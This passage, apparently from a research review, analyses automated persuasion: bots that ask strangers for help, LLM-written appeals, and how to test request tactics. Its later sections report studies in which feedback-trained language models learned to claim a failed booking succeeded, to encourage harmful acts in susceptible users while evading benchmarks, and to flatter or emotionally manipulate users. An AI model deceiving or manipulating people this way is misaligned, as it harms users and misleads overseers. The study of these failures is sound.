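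This approach lowers the cost of starting more than the cost of each request. Park and colleagues needed 40,000 sentences from paid workers to train their models, but after that an extra comment cost almost nothing. Assuming, for illustration, that each sentence took half a minute, the wages would come to $4,000. Krishna and colleagues expected to need new examples for each new subject. With a language model, adding a tactic or subject takes another line in the prompt.

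A system's reach grows for the same reason. The Instagram experiments covered travel, animals, shopping and food, which together accounted for at most 7% of the pictures posted under the hundred most popular hashtags for visual subjects. A general language model isn't limited to a fixed list of subjects. It can write a different appeal for each of the 24 audiences in the donation study, so the operator doesn't need to find writers who know those audiences.

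It is less clear whether the extra tailoring makes requests more effective. In the first donation experiment, personalised posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, personalised posts received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts. The model's posts were the same in both experiments, so they can't explain the change in results. The human posts were different, because each writer now addressed people like themselves. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of experiments, reports similarly mixed results. One study it covers found only a small benefit from personal data, whether the researchers put the data in the prompt, trained the model further, or used a second model to select the message most likely to persuade each person. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) also cites large studies in which tailored messages did little better than strong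 generic ones.

Caffier and colleagues also tested the effect of a wrong profile by showing people posts written for somebody unlike them, such as an appeal for young left-wing women shown to an older right-wing man. In both experiments, participants found the model's mismatched posts less persuasive than its generic ones, but there was no such drop for posts by human writers. One likely explanation is that the model tailored its posts more heavily, which made its mistakes easier to notice.

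A language model can also replace the bandit, though it doesn't do quite the same thing. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026) compared five methods of sending people a daily message about physical activity. The messages urged people to do something for their own benefit, not the sender's, but the two steps were the same as in the Instagram system. Over four weeks, 54 people, most of them young adults at a university, answered questions about their mood and wrote a few words about their day. An app then chose one of the methods at random, and each person rated the message from 1 to 5 for helpfulness.

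Fixed messages written by psychologists scored 2.62 on average when the app picked the technique at random and 2.76 when a contextual bandit picked it. Messages from a language model scored 3.79 when the model picked the technique itself, 3.89 when it also had the person's earlier messages and ratings, and 3.79 when a bandit picked the technique. So the improvement came from the writing, and the bandit added no measurable benefit. Interviews with nine participants suggest that the language model's messages scored higher because people wanted replies that took account of what they had written. One participant who had received a fixed message complained, "I gave this whole message for like nothing."

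This is only weak evidence against bandits. Each bandit had fewer than 200 ratings to learn from, and the researchers had limited it to four techniques because every additional option requires more data. They also measured how helpful people found the messages, not whether they exercised. When the language model chose freely, it based 60–70% of its messages on the benefits of exercise, while the bandits spread theirs more evenly over all four techniques. People also rated the model's most-used technique highest, so relying on it did little harm here. But a system that rarely tries other techniques can't learn which people would respond better to them.

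Combining the two methods keeps the exploration and makes the choice of tactic easier to inspect. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song and Hawkins, 2025), a bandit picks the type of message and a language model writes it. People accepted these messages about as well as those a language model produced alone, and the system used less text in its prompts and replies, which lowers the running cost. It also chose message types by an explicit rule that others could reproduce. When a language model does everything, there may be no record of which tactic it chose or why.

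Developers can instead train the language model to choose better strategies. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models left to find their own arguments were repetitive and often ineffective. Giving them a set of psychological strategies helped, but no strategy was best in every situation. The researchers then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make it favour the better one. The models became more persuasive by fitting the strategy to the situation. The targets were other language models, so the result may not carry over to people.

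A program can now also profile someone from what they have already written online. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) describes a system in which one model searches a person's past posts for those relevant to the subject, another summarises them in a short written profile, and a third uses the profile to predict whether a given comment will change the person's mind. Such a profile lets a program tailor its first message to a stranger, whereas Kaptein and van Halteren's system had to send someone several e-mails before its profile was useful.

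## What field experiments found

A field experiment tests a request on people going about their usual business, who often don't know that anyone is comparing wordings. Field experiments on automated requests have had mixed results on whether request tactics help. On Instagram, requests with any of the nine tactics drew more informative replies than the plain question. On Twitter, a plain request did better than the same request with a persuasive line added.

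### The Instagram trial

Park and colleagues used one basic question for each of their four subjects, such as "What animal is that?" for animals and "Where can I get that?" for shopping. The researchers posted 100 questions with each tactic, 100 plain questions, and 100 that crowd workers had reworded in whatever way they thought would get an answer. They waited 24 hours and paid other workers to judge whether each reply answered the question. Questions that got no reply, or a reply like "huh?", counted as failures.

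The table shows the informative response rates Krishna and colleagues report for the subject the writing models were trained on (the source domain) and for other subjects (the target domains).

| Tactic | Source domain | Target domains |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise compliment (learned) | 72.90% | 29.55% |
| Content compliment (learned) | 59.11% | 68.96% |
| Logical justification (learned) | 55.17% | 19.70% |
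| Interest matching (learned) | 45.31% | 85.38% |
| Answer attempt (rules) | 41.37% | 42.69% |
| Valence matching (rules) | 37.43% | 36.12% |
| Help request (rules) | 31.52% | 32.84% |
| Time scarcity (rules) | 24.63% | 26.27% |
| Random justification (rules) | 17.73% | 32.84% |
| Average of learned tactics | 58.12% | 50.89% |
| Average of rule-written tactics | 30.54% | 34.15% |
| Plain question | 15.76% | 13.13% |

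With 100 posts per tactic, these percentages should be whole numbers, but they are not. A likely explanation is that someone multiplied every figure by the same factor, about 0.985. Dividing by that factor gives whole numbers out of 100 in the source domain, such as 16 for the plain question and 74 for the expertise compliment, and whole numbers out of 30 in the target domains, such as 26 for interest matching. Samples of 100 also reproduce two of the published test statistics, which compare the plain question with learned tactics (8.17) and with rule-written tactics (3.05). The percentages would also fit counts out of 203, such as 32 for the plain question, but then all ten counts in the source domain would have to be even, which is unlikely. The source figures therefore seem to rest on 100 posts per tactic, as the researchers state, and the target figures probably on only 30.

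At these sample sizes, the 95% margin of error, which allows only for chance, is about 7 percentage points either way for the plain question in the source domain, 5 for the average of the learned tactics and 4 for the average of the rule-written ones. The learned tactics beat the plain question by 42 points, give or take 9, so chance can't explain the main result.

Chance could explain some of the smaller differences. In the source domain, a deadline beat the plain question by 9 points and an irrelevant reason ("I need new jeans") beat it by 2, but the margin of error on each difference is 10 points or more. The trial therefore provides no evidence that the irrelevant reason helps, which fits the doubts about the photocopier experiment. An explicit request for help beat the plain question by about 16 points, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

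The rates also depend on how the researchers chose posts for each tactic, and Krishna and colleagues do not say that they chose at random. If the compliments happened to go to people with fewer followers, who may have more time for strangers' comments, compliments would seem more effective than they are. The gap is so wide that some real effect is likely, but its size is less certain than the margins of error suggest.

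The answers seem to have been usable. Krishna and colleagues found that 93.01% of the questions suited the picture and could be answered, and that 95.52% of the replies to those questions were informative. They describe informative replies as correct, but a worker looking at a picture of a beach often can't tell whether a reply names the right place. This matters most for the answer attempt, because a question like "Is it Rome?" invites the reply "yes", which looks informative whether or not the person read the question carefully.

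### New subjects

When the researchers moved the writing models to new subjects, the success rate of expertise compliments fell by 43 points and that of interest matching rose by 40. Each tactic had only 30 posts, but both changes are larger than their margins of error, which are about 19 and 16 points. The success rate of logical justifications also fell, by 35 points. The other changes were small enough to be due to chance.

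Krishna and colleagues think expertise compliments did worse because the writing models depend heavily on the examples used to train them. A model trained to praise travellers may write poor compliments for someone who has photographed a meal. But this can't explain why interest matching improved, since a model should not write better about subjects missing from its training examples.

The other possibility is that the audience and the question changed along with the subject. Krishna and colleagues note that expertise compliments and logical justifications did well on posts about shopping but poorly on posts about animals and food. Someone who posts a picture of a new coat may enjoy hearing that she knows how to dress, and "I'd like to buy one" is an obvious reason to ask where it came from. It is harder to think of a reason to ask what animal is in a picture. On this explanation, expertise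 compliments might fail under pictures of animals even if a person wrote them. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed to train a model on each subject and compare it with the transferred model on the same posts.

### Does learning explain the gain?

The learned tactics had an average success rate of 58.12%, compared with 30.54% for the rule-written ones, but this doesn't show that machine learning caused the difference, because the two groups contained different tactics. The learned group had compliments, shared interests and sensible reasons, while the rule-written group had deadlines, guesses and irrelevant reasons. If compliments work better than deadlines, the same gap would appear no matter who or what wrote the sentences.

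The researchers' comparison with human writers supports this second reading. They had crowd workers write requests using all nine tactics and compared the response rates with the machine's. Response rates clearly differed between tactics, but overall they did not reliably differ between human-written and machine-written requests. The machine's learned tactics did better than human-written versions of the rule-based tactics, but not reliably better or worse than human-written versions of the same learned tactics.

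The practical benefit of learning was therefore a substantial saving, since a machine could write compliments about as effective as a person's without anyone paying a person for each one. The four learned tactics also all used wording that depended on the picture. The trial had no learned version of a deadline and no stock compliment such as "Nice photo!", so it can't show how much of the gain came from praise and how much from a remark specific to the post.

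### The test of the picker

The response rates come from requests for which the researchers had fixed the tactic in advance. To test the picker, they showed Mechanical Turk workers two versions of a request for the same post and asked which one they thought was more likely to get a response. They sent nothing to Instagram users in this test.

The workers preferred the picker's choice to a random tactic in 54.12% of 11,844 pairs, to the expertise compliment in 58.28% of 549 pairs, and to the workers' free rewording in 75.61% of 689 pairs. Krishna and colleagues write that raters chose it "54.12% more often", which would be a bigger advantage. The figures are almost certainly shares of pairs, though, because the binomial test they used here checks whether a share differs from one half. The advantage over a random tactic is very unlikely to be due to chance, given nearly 12,000 pairs, but it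 is only about 4 points above the 50% expected if the workers had no preference.

The picker had learned from the opinions of workers on the same site, so the test mainly shows that it could predict what such workers would say. In the exercise trial, people's opinions were a poor guide to what worked. Raters also preferred the picker's version to workers' free rewordings three times out of four, although the researchers had intended those rewordings, which they called the "oracle" condition, as a standard of how well a request could do. This is another reason for caution, since either ordinary people are poor at writing requests or raters reward something other than what makes a photographer reply. Only a live trial of picked tactics against random ones could settle this, and it could also compare both with the best single tactic.

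### Asking the right person

Each Instagram question went to the person who had taken or posted the picture, who usually knew the answer and could give it in a few words. Most volunteer projects first have to find such a person, and experiments on Wikipedia have measured how much matching tasks to volunteers helps.

SuggestBot is a program that recommends Wikipedia articles in need of work to existing editors, choosing articles similar to those each editor has worked on before. *Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods* (Chen, Farzan and colleagues, 2020) reports that in a 2007 study by Dan Cosley and colleagues, these personal recommendations led to nearly four times as many edits as random ones. This is about the same ratio as between the learned tactics and the plain question on Instagram, and SuggestBot achieved it by changing the task it suggested to each editor.

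Most requests can still go unanswered after a fourfold increase. *Leveraging Recommender Systems to Reduce Content Gaps on Peer Production Platforms* (Houtti, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) reports a later trial of SuggestBot, which ran from September to December 2022. In the trial, 281 active editors received 39,990 recommendations in sets of 30. They edited 599 of the recommended articles within 30 days, a rate of 1.5%, or a little under one article for every two sets. This rate is not comparable with the one on Instagram, because editing an article takes more effort than naming a beach, and nobody expects an editor to work through a list of 30.

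Houtti and colleagues tested whether looser matching would make editors less likely to take up suggestions. For a random part of each list, SuggestBot chose the best-matched article about a woman, about the Global South, or on an important topic such as medicine or climate change. To find one, it went further down its ranking, passing over about 700 to 870 candidates on average instead of 461. Editors took up 1.5% of the suggestions about women, 1.5% of those about the Global South and 1.1% of those on important topics. None of these rates was reliably lower than the rate for ordinary suggestions.

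This doesn't contradict the 2007 result, because even the looser suggestions came from a list of articles related to the editor's interests. It is also weaker evidence of no harm than it first appears. For articles about women, the best estimate is that the odds of an edit fell by about 11%, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of a third to a rise of a fifth. The estimate is rather imprecise, even with 40,000 requests, because only one in 67 succeeded.

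Chen and colleagues e-mailed 3,974 academic economists to ask for 10 to 20 minutes of comments on Wikipedia articles in their fields. Each e-mail addressed the economist by name and mentioned his or her field in the subject line. A program matched articles to each economist by searching for the keywords of his or her recent papers. The researchers randomly varied whether the e-mail said that the articles each had more than 1,000 views a month. They also randomly varied whether it said that the articles might cite the economist's own work, with or without a promise of public acknowledgement for the comments.

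Among economists who opened the simplest e-mail, 44.8% said they were willing. In an earlier unpublished experiment by two of the same researchers, only 2% of 9,532 psychologists agreed to review Wikipedia articles. Chen and colleagues think the reference to each economist's expertise may explain the difference, but the experiments involved different professions and e-mails, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one feature.

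The randomised comparison produced a much smaller effect. Mentioning a possible citation increased willingness by about 6 percentage points from a baseline of 45%, which the researchers report as a 13% rise, but only when the e-mail also mentioned the high readership. This increase was statistically significant on its own, but not after the researchers corrected for making several comparisons. There was stronger evidence that mentioning a citation reduced outright refusals, by 6.6 points, in e-mails that didn't mention high readership. Mentioning high readership by itself made no clear difference, nor did adding public acknowledgement to the promise of citations.

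Willingness was also a poor guide to how many people would do the work.

| Stage | Economists | Share of all e-mailed |
|---|---|---|
| Received the first e-mail | 3,974 | 100% |
| Opened it | 3,346 | 84% |
| Said they were willing | 1,603 | 40% |
| Commented on at least one article | 512 | 13% |

Only about a third of those who agreed went on to comment. If the experiment had ended with the first reply, more than a thousand people who never commented would have counted as successes. Similarly, in the travel-mug study, many students said they wanted a mug but few came to collect one.

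The 512 economists wrote 1,188 comments, and trained students rated their quality. Comments were longer and better when the wording of the Wikipedia article was closer to that of the economist's own abstracts. Economists who had been promised public acknowledgement also wrote better comments, though the promise hadn't made them more likely to agree to help. These findings are weaker than those about willingness, because the e-mails influenced who reached this stage. The promise of acknowledgement may have attracted more careful people instead of making people more careful. For each extra point on the seven-point quality scale, Wikipedia's editors were about 10 percentage points more likely to use the comment.

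### Plain requests on Twitter

The economists received an e-mail signed by two professors, but the requests that Savage, Monroy-Hernandez and Hollerer (2015) tested in *Botivist* came from accounts that openly identified themselves as bots, meaning that software ran them. For twelve days in April and May 2015, their program searched Twitter for people who had just used the Spanish words for "corruption" or "impunity". It randomly assigned each person to one of four tactics. Once it had three people for the same tactic, it sent them a joint message asking them to think of solutions together.

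The direct version asked, "Could we collaborate to brainstorm solutions to the problem of corruption?" The others each added a line about solidarity, what people would gain by taking part, or what they would lose by not taking part. Activists helped polish the wording. For each tactic, the program approached 282 people with 94 opening messages. When someone replied, it asked further questions in the same style.

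| Tactic | Added line | People who replied | Replies per bot message | Repliers who stayed on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | None | 94 (33%) | 81% | 94% |
| Gain | "We might improve our cities!" | 27 (10%) | 43% | 89% |
| Loss | "If not, our cities might suffer!" | 31 (11%) | 30% | 74% |
| Solidarity | "One for all, all for one!" | 23 (8%) | 21% | 82% |

The direct request drew about three times as many people as any of the others. The reply rate that Savage and colleagues emphasise, 81%, is the number of replies divided by the number of messages the bot sent, including its follow-up questions. The share of people who answered was 33%. The reply rate also understates the response to the solidarity tactic, because the bot sent each solidarity slogan as a separate message. Counting each request and its slogan as one message would double that tactic's rate to 43%, the same as for the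 gain tactic. The direct request did best by either measure.

The tactics also affected what people talked about. About a quarter of those who answered the loss version did not discuss corruption, and most of their replies used the word "bot". Many asked whether automated accounts should be involved in social problems. One person who declined to help wrote, "I can't collaborate with bots. I have a cultural bias."

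Of the four tactics, the solidarity messages received by far the most "favourites" and reposts but drew the fewest people who offered ideas. An activist group would therefore have judged them the best tactic for spreading a slogan and the worst for gathering proposals.

Savage and colleagues suggest that people distrust a bot with an obvious agenda more than a person with one. Data & Society's *Activist Bots*, an essay about the same project, asks whether it will matter that an automated agent "by nature cannot care". Both explanations are plausible, especially for a bot with slogans like "all for one". But nobody sent the same messages from human accounts, so the experiment can't rule out that people would have found the slogans tiresome from anyone.

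Each tactic also had only one opening line and its own account, so the experiment compared four particular messages. A better line about what people stood to gain might have done as well as the direct request. Chen and colleagues guarded against this problem by using three different phrases to tell economists that the articles might cite them. People in each group of three could also see each other's answers, which could have prompted them to join in, so the 94 people who replied to the direct version can't be treated as having decided independently. This makes the evidence less precise, but it is unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

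The best explanation for why added text helped on Instagram but hurt on Twitter may be that the successful Instagram tactics responded to something the person had made, while the Twitter lines were the same for everybody. Stock phrases on Instagram, such as deadlines, also had much less effect than the compliments. The favours differed in effort too. A photographer can name a place in two words, whereas a proposal to end corruption takes thought, and the 1978 photocopier experiment suggests that people examine larger requests more closely. These explanations come from comparing two trials that differed in tactics, tasks, language and year. Testing them would require a single trial that varies both the tactic and the task.

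### Effects after the first request

All the Instagram results cover only the first 24 hours after the question. A longer experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation website, shows why a later count can give a different answer. MovieLens relies on its users to add tags, short descriptions that help others search. In *Precision CrowdSourcing*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues showed pop-up requests to 2,978 users from December 2014 to March 2015 and compared these users with 137 who saw none. Each pop-up asked for three tags for a film the user had already rated. Users saw at most one pop-up a week and four in all.

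Users fulfilled 26.4% of the requests. 21.5% complied with a neutral request, compared with 26.3% when the heading asked them to help other users and 31.1% when it asked them to help MovieLens. Users tagged 30.2% of the obscure films they were asked about and 22.2% of the popular ones, although obscure films took longer to tag. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people saw their help with obscure films as harder to replace, or enjoyed the challenge. Users were no more or less likely to comply right after login than later in the visit.

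Over four months, users who saw requests added an average of 2.92 tags, compared with 2.31 for those who did not. (The separate averages for prompted and unprompted tags add up to about 2.7 and 2.4, a smaller gap.) But in the first two months, users who saw requests added fewer unprompted tags, an average of 1.21 against 2.08. There was no reliable difference in the next two months.

Zhao and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the drop. Requests may turn something people did for fun into work. They may also lead people to think that many others are being asked, so their own effort matters less, or that tags are wanted only when the site asks for them. If any of these is right, counting only the tags people add when asked overstates the benefit of asking, because some of those tags replace ones they would have added anyway.

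However, the evidence for the drop is fragile. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058), and only about a dozen of the comparison group's 137 members (8.8%) added any tags in the first two months. They averaged nearly 24 tags each, so one or two enthusiasts could have created much of the difference. A larger share of the users who saw requests (12.3%) added tags unprompted, so requests may have introduced some people to tagging even as the total fell.

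The comparison of wordings doesn't depend on that small group, because each wording went to roughly a thousand users. The appeal to help MovieLens had the highest compliance, but users who saw it then averaged only 0.94 unprompted tags in the first two months, compared with 1.27 after the neutral request and 1.41 after the appeal to help other users. A site that chose its wording by compliance alone would therefore have picked the one with the worst effect on voluntary work. Over four months, the appeal to help other users brought in the highest total, 2.81 tags per person, followed by 2.60 for the appeal to help MovieLens and 2.50 for the neutral request, but the order of these totals could be due to chance.

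Requests may also drive people away. Among users whose pop-ups appeared at login, 32.1% came back often enough to see all four, while 52.5% of the comparison group logged in that often. Yet Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in total logins over four months between people who saw requests and people who did not. The risk may therefore be limited to requests that interrupt people before they have done what they came to do.

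### How to test a request tactic

A sound test randomly assigns people to different versions of a request, one of which is the plain question. Without random assignment, a tactic may seem to work only because of who received it. Including the plain question lets researchers learn whether any tactic is worth using, not just which one works best. If a system will contact the same person several times, researchers should normally assign people rather than individual messages, because an irritating first message can affect the response to the second. If people can see each other's answers, as they could on Twitter, researchers should treat each group as a single unit.

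Researchers also need to decide in advance how many people to ask. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number needed for each version is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)²

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the response rates with and without the tactic. With 100 posts per version, a trial can reliably detect a rise from 16% to about 33%. To detect a rise from 15% to 18%, which is about what a personal greeting in an e-mail achieves, it needs about 2,400 people per version. A small trial will therefore miss most realistic effects, and the ones it does find will tend to look larger than they are, because only a lucky result is big enough to stand out.

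Testing many tactics at once creates a similar problem. If nine tactics have no effect and researchers compare each with the plain question in a separate test, there is a 37% chance that at least one will appear to make a difference. Chen and colleagues adjusted their results for this and registered their plan before the experiment. The simplest remedy is to test the winning version again on new people. Retesting matters more now that a language model can produce hundreds of wordings in a minute. Trying several wordings of each tactic also keeps the result from depending on one good or bad sentence.

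The people in a test should resemble those the system will eventually ask for help. Participants in the donation experiments with GPT-4.5 had signed up for a study, so their choices can show which of two appeals is more persuasive, but not how many strangers would stop scrolling to read either. The Instagram and Twitter trials did reach strangers, but in 2019 and 2015, when fluent automated comments were much rarer. A compliment that seemed charming then may look like spam to people who now get many of them.

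A trial should measure what the operator needs, counted over everyone who was asked. For the economists, that would be useful comments per e-mail sent, not the share who said yes among those who opened it. Someone should check a sample of answers against an independent source, ideally without knowing which tactic produced them. For example, a researcher could ask about places whose location is already known and see whether "Is it Rome?" gets more false answers than "Where is this place?" The trial should also run long enough to include later requests and contributions people would have made unasked.

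Negative effects on people who don't reply are harder to measure, since silence can mean indifference, annoyance or not having seen the message. Researchers can at least count complaints, blocks, deleted comments and people who leave the site. They can also let people opt out and see who does. Houtti and colleagues told SuggestBot's users about the experiment in every set of recommendations and let them opt out, and only one did. But these users had requested recommendations, so researchers shouldn't expect strangers to be as tolerant. A short survey of a random sample, including people who ignored the request, would reach those who were annoyed but did nothing about it.

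An effective tactic can reduce these burdens, because the system has to bother fewer people. At the Instagram rates, collecting 100 answers would take about 635 plain questions, of which 535 would get no useful reply. With the learned tactics, it would take about 172 questions, of which 72 would get no useful reply. But an operator who finds that requests work well may send more of them, and other operators may do the same. Savage and colleagues warned that many bots competing for volunteers could wear out people's willingness to help, and proposed that platforms tell each bot whom the others have already approached. An operator's own experiment would not detect this damage, because its comparison group would also be receiving other operators' requests.

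## What a system learns when it is rewarded for replies

*Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction* (Krishna, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that learned from people's replies, whereas the 2019 Instagram picker learned from workers' opinions of its requests. For eight months, the 2022 system posted questions such as "What kind of bird is this?" under strangers' Instagram photographs, and the researchers used the answers to train software that answers questions about pictures. The system learned which questions to ask, with no list of compliments or other tactics to choose from.

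The 2022 system used reinforcement learning, the broader family of trial-and-error methods that includes the contextual bandit. It was more complicated than a bandit because each batch of answers improved the picture software, which changed which questions were worth asking next.

### A reward with two parts

The reward for a question was

*R* = *α* · *R*<sub>interaction</sub> + (1 − *α*) · *R*<sub>knowledge</sub>

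where *α* is a number between 0 and 1. The interaction reward estimates how likely people are to give an informative answer. It came from a classifier that the researchers kept retraining on the system's past questions, with those that had brought in new information as positive examples and the rest as negative ones. The knowledge reward was the picture software's uncertainty about the answer. If the software couldn't yet recognise deer, a question about a deer scored high, and the score fell as people identified deer in other photographs.

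The numbers in this example are invented, but they show what *α* does.

| Question | Interaction reward | Knowledge reward | *R* if *α* = 1 | *R* if *α* = 0.5 | *R* if *α* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the shirt? | 0.50 | 0.10 | **0.50** | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| What material is the counter? | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.35 | **0.43** | 0.50 |
| Are these tools for a left-handed person? | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.38 | **0.70** |

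If only replies count (*α* = 1), the system asks about the shirt, whose colour it can probably recognise already. If only knowledge counts (*α* = 0), it asks about the tools, and hardly anyone answers. It asks about the counter when *α* is between 0.4 and about 0.73.

Krishna and colleagues tested three versions of the system: one with both rewards, and one with each reward alone. Each version chose a kind of question, and a fixed component then put the question into words. A fourth version, the baseline, used both rewards but could also change how it built its sentences. The researchers also hired people to edit questions to get more answers without changing the information requested.

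| Version | Informative responses at the end | Accuracy of the picture software |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 33% (from 22%) | 39.44% |
| Knowledge reward only | 12.3% | 31.4% |
| Interaction reward only | Highest of the four systems | Little improvement |
| Baseline | 6%, when the researchers stopped it | Answers of little use |
| Questions edited by people | 37% | Not applicable |

One sentence in the paper swaps the 12.3% and 6% figures, but the rest of the text makes clear that the baseline was the version the researchers stopped. It had begun to ask incoherent questions, which people ignored, so it had few successes to learn from and got worse.

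The version with both rewards reached its 33% over 236,000 questions, which brought in about 70,000 answers. The version rewarded only for knowledge asked about 275,000 questions but got about 30,000 answers, because its questions grew longer and harder. For the same number of answers, the two versions improved the picture software about equally, so the interaction reward helped by getting more answers, not better ones. The version rewarded only for interaction also got plenty of answers, but it did little good because nearly all of them were to easy questions about the time of day and colours.

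Even with both rewards, the system came to ask easier questions. It asked more often about materials, colours and whether something was in the picture, and less often about how many things there were, what people were doing and why. The answers it collected therefore left out much of what people find tiresome to explain.

A system can also learn a request tactic that nobody gave it. Stanford HAI's *Is This a Deer I See?* (2022), an article about the project, gives an example. "What type of animal is that?" might get a sarcastic answer or none, while "Is that a dog I see?" is more likely to get the reply that it's a deer. The second question is the answer attempt from the 2019 list, and a system that keeps whatever gets replies could find it by trial and error.

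### What a reply leaves out

An answer counted the same whether the photographer enjoyed giving it, felt obliged to, or hoped it would make the stranger go away. Krishna and colleagues describe the interaction reward as a way to learn a community's "prosocial norms", and a system can learn from silence which questions people don't care to answer. But people also answer requests that violate norms, such as the survey letter with a veiled threat.

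A reply is only a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for useful, willingly given help. Suppose an honest question sent to 100 people gets 30 willing replies. A message that makes people feel guilty gets 40 replies from the same number of people, but 15 of those who answer later wish they hadn't. That leaves only 25 willing replies, yet a system rewarded for the total will learn to send the guilt message. Such a reward does not discourage guilt or false praise if they work.

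The 2022 system had little chance to learn anything like this because it could only ask questions, and workers on Mechanical Turk checked each one for offensiveness before it was sent. A language model can write any sentence, so a flaw in its reward can do more damage.

### Manipulation of simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a language model learns when it is rewarded for replies that users rate well. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model to give well-rated replies more often and badly rated ones less often, then collected new conversations.

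In one scenario, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed out of their sight. They tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had gone through, or to raise doubts about whether they should travel. In another scenario, users told a therapy chatbot they wanted to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs. They gave good ratings to encouraging replies, and within a few rounds the model was encouraging them.

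Few real users would reward such replies, so the researchers then gave this weakness to only 2% of the therapy users. The model learned to encourage that 2% and continued to give everyone else sensible advice. If *r*<sub>s</sub> is the average reward from susceptible users and *r*<sub>o</sub> the average from the others, training maximises

0.02 *r*<sub>s</sub> + 0.98 *r*<sub>o</sub>

A model that had to treat everyone alike would lose far more from the 98% than it gained from the 2%. But this model received a description of each user, so it could raise *r*<sub>s</sub> without lowering *r*<sub>o</sub>. A system that asks for help could do the same if it had a persuasion profile of each person.

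Standard tests were poor at detecting the change. On benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery), the manipulative models often scored about the same as the original. They behaved well with most users, so a test could easily miss the problem if its conversations didn't resemble those with susceptible users.

The experiment shows that training can find a weakness in users if there is one, but not how common such manipulation is, because Williams and colleagues wrote the weaknesses into their simulated users. The descriptions of the users also suggested which ones were gullible, although the result held without that hint. The researchers saw similar effects in Google's Gemma 2 models, but all the models they trained are small and old by the standards of 2026. Better evidence has since come from companies that trained chatbots on the approval of real users.

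### Training on real approval

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta that used the heart users can attach to a reply from the company's chatbot. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts, and randomly assigned users to one of the three. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

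| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users gave hearts to about one reply in a thousand, so the 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The gain was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and its scores for safety and helpfulness fell.

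The chatbot also began to say goodbye for no reason. People often give a heart as they leave, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one, and the model that predicted hearts learned this correlation. When the weight on hearts was largest, the chatbot repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, its account can't show how much the ratings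 alone contributed.

The new version did well in a trial with a small number of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and launched the model because users had liked it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it risky to use thumbs-up data at all. The episode at least shows that a trial can't detect this kind of fault if it measures success by the same approval that caused the fault.

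### What flattery does to users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 language models endorsed something a person had done or proposed. They report that the models did so 49% more often than people. This is probably a gap in percentage points, since it matches the average of the figures for the three sets of messages (48, 51 and 47). In one set, made up of posts whose writers other readers had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models were of GPT-4o's generation, so current rates may differ.

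The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. After eight exchanges, people whose chatbot endorsed them rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

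A system that learns from ratings or return visits would therefore learn to endorse people, even when this harms their relationships. The size of the effect is harder to judge. The study had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from people's dislike of the one that criticised them. It also measured whether people intended to apologise or come back, not whether they did.

A reward for long conversations might also favour romantic messages. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations went on more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. The romantic messages may not be the cause, since people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to turn romantic. But a model trained on such logs to predict long conversations would score romantic messages highly whether or not they caused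 anyone to stay, just as Meta's model scored goodbyes highly.

### When users say goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants, and most earn more the longer people use them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these chatbots do when a user tries to leave. They first looked at three collections of conversations and found that users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of them, depending on the collection, and more often in longer conversations. An app can therefore often detect when someone is about to leave.

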